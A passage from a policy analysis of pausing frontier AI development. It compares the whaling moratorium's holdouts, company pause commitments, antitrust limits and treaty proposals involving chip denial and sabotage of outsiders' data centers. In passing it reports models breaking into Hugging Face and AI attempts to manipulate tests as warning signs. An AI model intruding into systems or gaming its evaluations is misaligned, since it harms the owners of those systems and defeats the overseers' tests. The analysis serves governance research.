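The threats worked until about 1986 and had little effect afterward. In the mid-1980s Japan's fleet caught fish worth several hundred million dollars a year in American waters, much more than it earned from whales. The United States offered not to certify Japan if it withdrew its objection. Conservation groups sued, arguing that the law required certification, but in 1986 the Supreme Court upheld the deal by five votes to four.

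Meanwhile, the United States was reserving more of the fish for American boats. By 1988, when it punished Japan for research whaling, it had almost no fishing rights left to take away. It could still have banned imports, but no president has done so over whaling. A coalition that controlled AI chips could similarly lose its power over outsiders if its members kept all the chips for themselves or the outsiders learned to make their own.

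The penalties' influence on the Soviet Union is harder to judge. The country had few fishing rights in American waters to lose, and its whaling fleet was old.

### Whalers under other flags

Before the moratorium, owners could avoid the IWC's rules by registering their ships in countries that didn't enforce them or hadn't joined. From 1950 to 1956 the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis ran a whaling fleet whose factory ship flew the flag of Panama. Panama belonged to the IWC but didn't enforce its rules, and the fleet killed protected and undersized whales. In the 1970s the *Sierra* hunted whales in the Atlantic under the flags of Somalia and Cyprus, neither of which was a member.

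The *Sierra* sold its meat to Japan, the main market for whale meat. In 1979 Japan banned imports from countries outside the IWC. The ban made whaling outside the IWC much less profitable and, together with the American threats, helped persuade Chile, Peru, South Korea and Spain to join. By 1982 almost every state with a whaling industry was a member. Pirate whaling ended largely because Japan closed its market, which was easier than finding every ship.

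Earlier cheating by a member state did more damage than the whaling that continued under the moratorium. Soviet fleets hid the killing of about 180,000 whales between 1948 and 1973, and the rest of the world learned the full extent only in the 1990s. The Environmental Investigation Agency (2024) counts a little over 44,000 whales killed by Japan, Norway and Iceland in almost four decades under the moratorium.

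### Why partial membership was enough

If whaling had continued at the 1981 rate, whalers would have killed about 490,000 whales between 1986 and August 2024. By that measure, the three holdouts undid about 9 percent of what the moratorium set out to achieve. They undid no more than that because the harm from whaling adds up one whale at a time, so Norway's hunt doesn't cancel the benefit of Soviet ships no longer whaling.

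The holdouts' effect on the moratorium depended partly on which whales they hunted. They have mostly hunted minke whales, which are fairly numerous, and no one has reported a blue whale catch since the moratorium began. If a single state had hunted the last few hundred animals of a species, it could have wiped the species out no matter how carefully other states behaved. Whaling would then have resembled the weakest-link risk that many people see in AI.

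The opt-out probably also helped the IWC survive. Norway kept its objection and has never left. Iceland, which had no valid objection, and Japan, which withdrew its own, both eventually left. Three cases can't prove much, but they fit the idea that a state will stay in an agreement it dislikes if it can refuse the part it dislikes most. The ozone treaty allowed no reservations, but it could offer members money and trade in return.

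Keeping a state in an agreement is useful only if it then behaves differently from an outsider. Norway is in the IWC and Japan is not, but their conduct is hard to distinguish. Both hunt a few hundred whales a year in their own region. Norway reports its catches to the IWC, but the Animal Welfare Institute, another campaign group, accuses it of withholding other data and dropping the IWC's scientific requirements for setting quotas. Japan says it follows the IWC's method for setting quotas.

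### Did whaling simply stop paying?

Some people doubt that the moratorium deserves much of the credit. The catch had already fallen by more than 80 percent before the vote, from about 70,000 whales a year in the 1960s. Several species had become too rare to be worth hunting, and vegetable oils had replaced whale oil in margarine and soap. Britain, the United States and Australia had given up commercial whaling by the end of 1978. ThePrint reports that people in Japan ate less whale once other meat became easier to get.

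The holdouts' behavior since then supports this view. Norway leaves three-quarters of its quota uncaught. Iceland's whalers had caught 85 of their 150 permitted fin whales by mid-September, and in 2025 they didn't hunt at all because prices in Japan were too low. Japan can set its own limits, but in 2025 it caught only 326 of the 413 whales it allowed, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Initial allocations of TAC for 2026*. Its government has subsidized the industry for years.

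Yet demand did not fall nearly fast enough to explain the 95 percent drop in the total catch in the five years after 1986. Norwegians evidently still wanted whale meat during that time, because after Norway resumed commercial whaling, its catch rose from 226 whales in 1993, including those caught for research, to 736 in 2014. The ban itself may also have reduced demand, since it closed most foreign markets and left many young people in whaling countries with no taste for the meat.

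Most likely, the moratorium and the American threats ended large-scale whaling sooner than the market would have, and weak demand then kept the holdouts small. The holdouts could have expanded, since other countries had stopped competing with them and some of the whales they hunted were becoming more numerous. A pause in AI would give the same advantage to a company that kept going, but the whalers had too few customers to use it.

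An AI holdout would not have that problem, since it could take over the paused companies' customers and grow quickly. The three whaling states' catch has shrunk, but if it doubled every year, in four years it would grow from today's 830 whales to more than the whole world killed in 1981. An agreement on AI that tolerated a few small holdouts might therefore look successful at first and fail within a few years.

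Rising profits would also make penalties less effective. Japan gave up its objection when its fishing in American waters was worth many times more than its whaling. A state that expected frontier AI to transform its economy would be very unlikely to give it up to protect an industry like fishing. To influence it, the members would have to threaten something it valued even more than AI, or withhold the chips it needed to build AI.

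## Will AI companies hold back if some rivals do not?

No leading AI company now promises to slow its frontier development while its rivals carry on. Some have withheld a single model or temporarily stopped part of their research. Anthropic expects it would do more if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and OpenAI has proposed limits for all labs to share. Companies' promises used to depend mainly on how dangerous their own models were, but now depend much more on what competitors do.

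### From thresholds to rivals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, called on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei says a pause made little sense then anyway, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

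Companies tied their promises to tests of their own models. From September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu, but not DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba. The promises had no legal force, and each company chose its own thresholds.

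Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, since Anthropic's own model would then add little to the risk.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause AI development unilaterally. It said that tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might be unable to implement the strictest safeguards. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

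Some people felt misled. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees said the old policy bound the company the way Odysseus was tied to the mast to keep him from following the Sirens. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, criticizes Anthropic for giving up hard commitments but credits it with admitting this instead of breaking them silently.

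In mid-2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine AI developers for the Future of Life Institute. They concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The institute favors aggressive action on AI risk and several reviewers share its concerns, so the grades are not neutral.

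### What the frameworks now allow

Anthropic's July 2026 policy contains two promises to delay development, both of which depend on competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably doubled the pace of AI progress by automating research.

The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then delay until it can argue convincingly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then match their protection and delay until it does.

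Neither promise applies when at least one close competitor is careless, which may well be the most likely case. OpenAI is about two months behind Anthropic, and Google and Moonshot are about three months behind. If each of these three companies independently had an 80 percent chance of making a convincing safety argument, there would be only a 51 percent chance that all three could, and Anthropic would still need strong evidence that they could. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it does not commit to doing so.

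OpenAI's clause concerns safeguards it already has. In April 2025 it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm, and it would have to stay more protective than the other developer. A company that made full use of such a clause could end up only slightly safer than its least careful rival. OpenAI was rewriting the policy containing the clause in August 2026.

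Google's and Meta's safety rules also depend on what rivals do, though less obviously. Google can judge its security adequate if it matches the security others apply to similar models. Meta's framework of February 2025 treated a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so if a rival released an equally dangerous model, Meta's could stop counting as critical.

| Company and date | What rivals do | What follows |
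|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None is close | It delays if necessary, while its lead lasts |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | All the close ones are careful | It matches them, and delays if necessary |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A close one is careless | It has no duty to delay |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It may relax its own, within limits |
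| Google, April 2026 | They apply similar security | It may judge its own adequate |
| Meta, February 2025 | One releases an equally dangerous model | Its own may no longer count as critical |

### June to November 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay about AI that designs its own successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same. The essay did not commit Anthropic to doing so, and no other company signed it. Anthropic wanted well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with agreed rules for what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Pigman reports in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* that some White House officials and competitors saw Anthropic's focus on extreme risks as a strategy for slowing rivals.

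*Pacing the Frontier* followed on July 28 and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Its signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan (The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). Only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have endorsed the statement as companies, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs the same day for talking about doom (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*).

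Signing did not commit anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). One signer from Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

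The calls grew stronger in September, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On September 6 Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Two days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same argument about countries that Anthropic had made about companies, saying the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

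On September 12 Amodei proposed three steps:

- each frontier company gives outside evaluators access like that of its employees
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones

Anthropic committed itself only to the first, and gave METR staff such access in October. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, responded favorably to the essay. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) adds Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Neither paper names anyone from Meta or a Chinese developer. Agreeing with the essay did not commit anyone to act.

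The US and Chinese governments both rejected the idea on September 14. President Trump wrote that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, called the American discussion "fear-mongering" that would hamper global governance (Forlini 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). Later that month, the two countries agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because the United States was leading.

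Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House accord on September 29. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists its main terms as internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary, and the companies were already doing some of what they promised. Neither the accord nor the Paris Call in November limited the pace of development.

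On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. This comes closest to a shared rule on capability, but only OpenAI proposed it and it binds nobody yet. Companies can't promise to stop when their rivals do unless they agree on what counts as stopping, so they need a common measure of capability. Altman and Brockman suggested using how well a model predicts text. Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's figures and an offer to collaborate, but objected that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

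### How many rivals have to agree?

If a company promises to pause only when all its rivals do, any one of them can prevent the pause by refusing. Naming just a few rivals makes the condition easier to meet, but the others can catch up during the pause. Anthropic's phrase "at or near the frontier" doesn't specify which rivals count. It covers one rival if it means developers within about two months of the leader, and about nine if it means those within a year.

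The table compares three possible groups, assuming that a single refusal prevents the pause, that companies decide independently, that outsiders keep improving at the leaders' former pace, and that the pause ends when the first outsider catches up. The average length of the pause is the chance that everyone agrees multiplied by the time the first outsider takes to catch up.

| Companies that must agree | Time until an outsider catches up | Average pause if each has a 10% chance of refusing | Average if each has a 20% chance |
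|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 3 months | 2.4 months | 1.9 months |
| Those two, Google and Moonshot | 6 months | 3.9 months | 2.5 months |
| About ten, all within a year of the leaders | 12 months | 4.2 months | 1.3 months |

The largest group does slightly better than the others when refusals are rare, but it does worst when they are more common. In practice the Chinese companies would probably decide together, because their government could decide for them. The largest group is therefore more likely to agree than the table suggests if Beijing is willing, but has no hope of agreeing if Beijing is not.

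Companies could also start with a short pause. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, could stop for three months and extend the pause only if Google and Moonshot joined. They would risk most of their lead but give the others evidence that they were serious, and formal models suggest that restraint depends on that kind of trust.

Conditional promises can also fail when everyone is sincere. If Anthropic promised to pause once OpenAI had, and OpenAI promised to pause once Anthropic had, both could keep their promises forever without pausing. They would need a common starting date, or someone to collect the promises and announce when there were enough. A minimum participation clause does this for a treaty, but companies might break the law by arranging it among themselves.

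### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They condemn a few kinds whatever the companies' reasons, and these usually include agreements to limit output. As Felstead explains, a joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

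Safety may be a weak defense even if a court agrees to weigh the companies' reasons. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would make buildings and other works dangerous. The court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to a pause that outsiders monitored and that only a failed safety test could start, because the danger from AI is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who aren't customers.

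The risk depends on the design. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a system in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops related work and notifies the others, who stop too. Everyone resumes once the necessary precautions are in place. Felstead assesses the legal risk of its different versions:

| Version | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
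| The companies agree to pause together | High, with possible automatic condemnation |
| Each company contracts separately with the same auditor | Lower, but one company's failed test still stops another's work |
| The law requires the pause | Largely none, because the companies are obeying the law |

For a pause to work, the companies would need firm commitments, notification, verification and penalties for defecting. A plaintiff could cite all of these as evidence that the companies had an agreement.

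The companies' public statements have already led to a lawsuit. In September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as Musk's AI business is now known, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint cites Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's statement that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public promises to slow down if others do could help a plaintiff argue that there was an agreement, though similar behavior by competitors does not prove one by itself.

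Companies that lose in court must pay plaintiffs three times their damages. If ten million subscribers had each lost $5 a month over a one-year pause, the companies would owe $1.8 billion.

Lawyers suggest several ways around the problem. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would accept, and they have opened an inquiry into cooperation among competitors. But guidance would not bind private plaintiffs or state governments. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also proposes legislation modeled on existing protections for information sharing and joint research. The cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds, though Felstead considers it the least likely in the near term.

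AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging" (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that seek both regulation and exemptions (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Others think existing law already distinguishes genuine safety cooperation from collusion. This is one of two positions that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors.

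An exemption would let willing companies pause together but would not force unwilling ones to join. A legal requirement would do both within the United States, but it would not apply to Moonshot or DeepSeek.

### Cheap promises and moats

Critics say that companies give up nothing by making conditional pledges. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the July signers, "They could just stop." Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf also rejects Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank supervisors, who are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

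Anthropic's answer to Sinofsky is that stopping alone would only change which company leads. That is a good argument against a long unilateral pause but a weaker one against short delays, some of which companies have already made. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face incident, and on September 28 it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. In each case the company was responding to a specific danger from its own models and could hold back without ceasing to compete.

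Promises that require sacrifice can also fail if the company decides for itself when they apply. OpenAI has pledged to pause development if a model reaches its "critical" risk level. Nolan reports that several outside experts think the models that attacked Hugging Face may have reached that level, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

Critics also say the pledges protect the leading companies from competition. Boris Babic of the University of Hong Kong calls Amodei's plan self-serving and an attempt to keep a vanishing lead over China. Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years despite charges of hype and regulatory capture, and has tried to put caution ahead of speed. But he also writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead, which is unlikely to reassure people who suspect the plan is meant to protect both.

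A slowdown would protect the leading companies only if their rivals were also held back. If it bound only Anthropic and OpenAI, their rivals would gain ground every month. The leaders would stay ahead if the slowdown also kept followers from closing the gap, or if the US government kept chips from everyone behind them while they slowed down. Amodei wants the United States to seek a speed limit with China and also to refuse to sell China advanced chips, so Chinese developers have some reason to suspect that they would stay behind.

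## How would proposed AI treaties deal with states that do not join?

A government can order its own companies to slow down but not foreign ones, so anyone proposing an AI treaty has to decide how members should deal with states that do not join. The most detailed proposal, the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would deny outsiders AI chips and let members attack an outsider's data centers as a last resort. Other proposals rely on threats of sabotage without a treaty, or on a pact between the United States and China that places no obligations on third states. Denying chips would probably hold most outsiders back for a few years. None of the proposals offers a safe way to stop a determined nuclear-armed holdout.

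### The limits in the draft agreement

The draft is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. It limits compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
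| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Keeping more than 16 H100 chips together (about $500,000 worth in 2025) | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24, so the owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could not easily break the ban. The upper limit is strict, at about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for V3 in 2024. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded it by mid-2025, and their owners could keep using them.

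The United States and China would govern the agreement through an Executive Council, where each has a veto. They could add other states, but MIRI's *Summary* describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of these two. The draft has no minimum participation clause, so the agreement could start with two members.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might never formally join a treaty, because China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is also outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA. They suggest a similar arrangement for AI, under which Taiwan could follow the treaty's rules without joining it.

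### What outsiders would lose

Under the draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to non-members. They would also need permission to sell outsiders any other chip made with a 28-nanometer or finer process, which includes the main processors in modern phones and laptops. An outsider's supply of ordinary electronics could therefore depend on a body that the United States and China controlled. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors could check how the chips were used, though Scher and colleagues note that members could ban this too.

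Members could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, or help anyone abroad do it. This rule is meant to stop companies from moving their work to non-member countries. MIRI argues in a companion essay that researchers who move to such a country and continue the banned research should risk arrest, and that members should pay for safer jobs for former AI developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Members could keep track of that many people, but even a few departures could help a non-member considerably.

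The essay also recommends banning imports of AI services from non-members, so that their companies could not undercut those that bear the cost of the rules. The draft itself does not include this ban. To reward joining, MIRI suggests giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, offering poorer countries technical help and having richer members pay a share of the monitoring costs. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined trade bans with payments.

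If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could take what the draft calls protective actions. They would normally begin with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by military force. A member would need credible evidence and would have to explain its action publicly. It would also have to stop once the threat had ended, and could not use the action to take territory.

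Any member could act alone, and the council would review the action. The other members would promise not to retaliate, but the state under attack would not have made that promise, and a treaty cannot bind a state that has not accepted it. The draft therefore appeals to the right of self-defense in the UN Charter, and lawyers disagree about whether that right covers an attack on a threat that has not yet materialized.

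The draft also treats unauthorized training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Even if Mistral's 3,800 chips were no faster than H100s, a training run on them could pass 10^24 FLOP in about eight days. If France stayed out, ordinary commercial training there could in principle count as grounds for protective action. The requirement that force be necessary and proportionate would presumably prevent a strike on Mistral, but the French government would have to trust the members to interpret it that way.

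Leaving would be harder than staying out. A departing member would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. This would stop a state from joining to obtain chips and then leaving with them, but it might also deter governments with doubts from joining. The rule also seems hard to enforce against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips.

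### Could it work with only some states?

Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China, with no enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They think a determined coalition led by the two countries could do much better by bringing in most other capable states and suppressing development in the rest. MIRI likewise argues in its essay that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker" as long as the members control advanced chips, the factories that make them and cloud access.

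The essay acknowledges several risks. Companies in member states would lose business to less careful foreign rivals and might lobby against joining. Members might secretly move research to a country without inspectors. A state that thought it was close to superintelligence could rush to build it, and members that doubted they could stop it might abandon the agreement and race too. MIRI also concedes that partial membership slows the most cautious states but not the most reckless.

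Watching outsiders costs money as well. Suppose that 20 states have enough computing power to matter, that watching each outsider costs one unit a year, and that members share the cost equally:

| Members | Outsiders to watch | Cost per member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 19 | 1 | 0.05 |

The burden on each member is highest at the start, when the agreement most needs to attract new members. MIRI expects the United States and China to carry much of this burden early on, which would make joining less burdensome for smaller states. But its draft agreement encourages members to help watch outsiders without requiring it, so the other members could leave the monitoring to American and Chinese intelligence, which would be another form of free riding.

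More outsiders also means more places to hide a project. If each of ten outsiders had an independent 5 percent chance of hiding a project, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 40 percent. The draft allows short-notice inspections of its members, but outsiders have no duty to let inspectors in. Members would have to rely on satellites, spies and informants, and the draft offers the informants asylum.

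### How long would chip controls last?

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A non-signatory would need about 29,000 modern chips to finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days, but only 290 to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in the same time.

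As algorithms improve, the larger run would also fit into a cluster small enough to be hard to find. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A later estimate by Ho and colleagues was sixfold. The last column assumes that restrictions on research slow the threefold rate to about 1.7-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale.

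| Chips needed for the run | Sixfold gains a year | Threefold gains | Threefold gains at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 1.9 years | 3.1 years | 6 years |
| 100 | 3.2 years | 5.2 years | 10 years |

If a pause needed to last a decade, members could thus lose the ability to find the clusters that mattered before it ended. They would have more time if the truly dangerous systems took 100 times as much compute as today's frontier, which would add 2.6 years to each figure in the sixfold column, 4.2 in the threefold column and 8.4 in the last.

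*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) identifies a related problem in Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause AI development from 2035 to 2040 at the level of top human experts. Their stock of compute would keep growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less time each year to reach the frozen frontier. So would a state outside the agreement that could make or buy more chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the council cap chip production, but only in member states.

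The draft restricts research to slow these gains, but the restrictions would not bind non-signatories. MIRI replies that a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. That seems plausible for a state starting from scratch, but less so for one that could recruit experienced researchers or use a stolen model to do the research.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

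Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, doubt that a voluntary halt would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities it would ban. They argue that rival powers can already deter one another, because any state that tried to use AI to dominate the world, or risked losing control of its AI, could expect rivals to disable its AI project. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

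Rivals would start by spying on the project. They could then tamper with its training data or make its chips fail. After that, they could openly attack the data center's software, cooling or power supply. The next steps would be missile strikes on the data center and, in the worst case, threats against targets unrelated to AI. To keep a conflict limited, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make these steps clear in advance, build data centers far from cities and accept inspections that distinguish ordinary AI services from dangerous projects.

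Hendrycks and colleagues propose an arrangement that relies on the threat of sabotage and requires no signatures, so no state can weaken it by refusing to join. They treat terrorist groups and small pariah states separately, and would deny these actors chips because the threat may not deter them.

Middle powers fit neither category well. The United States could probably sabotage an Indian project, but India might be unable to sabotage an American one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, points out that deterrence works only if states can detect a dangerous project and disable it before it gives its owner a decisive advantage. They might be unable to detect or disable a project that is small, scattered or secret.

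Rivals might also attack too readily. Under MAIM, any one rival that finds a project unacceptable may attack it, so the most fearful government effectively decides which projects are safe from attack. If each of five rivals had an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a dangerous one, the chance of at least one wrongful attack would be 41 percent. Inspections could reduce these mistakes, but they would require some of the cooperation that MAIM was meant to make unnecessary.

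MAIM also depends on rivals being able to see inside each other's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues advise against trying to make AI companies secure against a superpower's spies, partly because this could cause escalation. But during a pause, weak security would help an outsider steal a frontier model. Destroying the outsider's data center afterward would not destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last decades, and they hope states will use the time to build better ways to check on each other.

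### Narrower pacts and wider coalitions

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a more modest arrangement in which the United States and China agree in advance on signs that AI is becoming dangerous faster than safeguards can keep up. These could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. If the signs appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. Neither would have to trust the other, provided that cheating was likely enough to be discovered and had consequences serious enough to deter it. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also urges the two governments to discuss a slowdown.

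Two states could negotiate such a pact faster than a global treaty, and it would take nothing away from third states, but it would give the signatories no authority over them. The signatories might also miss warning signs in a country that had not joined, because many of these would be visible only inside a developer's offices. In June 2026 Amodei set a higher bar for a pause, saying that all the relevant players, including adversaries, would have to agree to it, according to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*.

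The United States and China could put pressure on states that do not join an AI treaty by listing those that cloud companies and chip sellers should avoid. The Financial Action Task Force, whose risk group Wagman previously chaired, uses a similar method to enforce international standards against money laundering. It publicly lists countries with weak controls, whether or not they are members, and banks around the world treat those countries with more caution.

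In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a larger founding group of the NATO countries and China. This group would include the Netherlands, home of ASML, but not Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, so its members could not control the chip supply without help. Finke expects them to press other states to sign, and thinks every state able to host frontier development would probably sign. But the proposal is meant to work even if some don't, and even if members cannot forcibly stop anyone.

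Under Finke's proposal, members could leave the agreement and resume development if an outsider was about to overtake them. Finke recommends a notice period of four months, the fastest time in which a frontier data center has been built so far. Scher and colleagues' draft sets the period at twelve months, which would give an outsider time to build a data center in four months and complete a 100-day training run before a member was free to resume development. A short notice period protects members from outsiders, but it also makes the agreement easier to abandon for other reasons.

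Only the proposal for middle powers to start a treaty without the United States or China sets a numerical threshold, 20 percent of the world's output and population. If an American or Chinese company approached superintelligence, member states could withhold chipmaking machines and memory chips.

| Proposal | Who must join at the start | What outsiders lose | If an outsider nears the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
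| Scher and colleagues | The United States and China | Chips, chipmaking machines and help with research | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Nobody | Chips, for terrorists and pariah states | Rivals sabotage the project |
| Wagman | The United States and China | Nothing under the pact itself | The pact gives the two no authority over it |
| Finke | NATO countries and China | Members press them to sign | Members can leave after four months |
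| Middle powers | States with 20 percent of world output and population | Some trade with members | Members can withhold chipmaking supplies |

### Would coercion risk a nuclear war?

Five of the ten states that might follow the United States and China to the frontier have nuclear weapons: France, Britain, India, Russia and Israel. Scher and colleagues cite past actions against Iran and Iraq, including the 2025 airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites, as precedents for protective actions, but neither country had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s, but it never did so. The historical record offers little reason to think that members would bomb a data center in Russia.

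Whether treaty members should attack a non-member's AI project depends on how dangerous the project is. Suppose the project has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and a strike has an even chance of stopping it. The strike would remove 5 percentage points of risk. If nuclear war would be equally bad, the strike makes sense only if it has less than a 5 percent chance of starting one. If the project is 95 percent likely to end in disaster, the cutoff rises to 47.5 percent. MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods, which helps explain why its draft treaty allows military action. A government that thought the risk was 1 percent would consider the same strike reckless.

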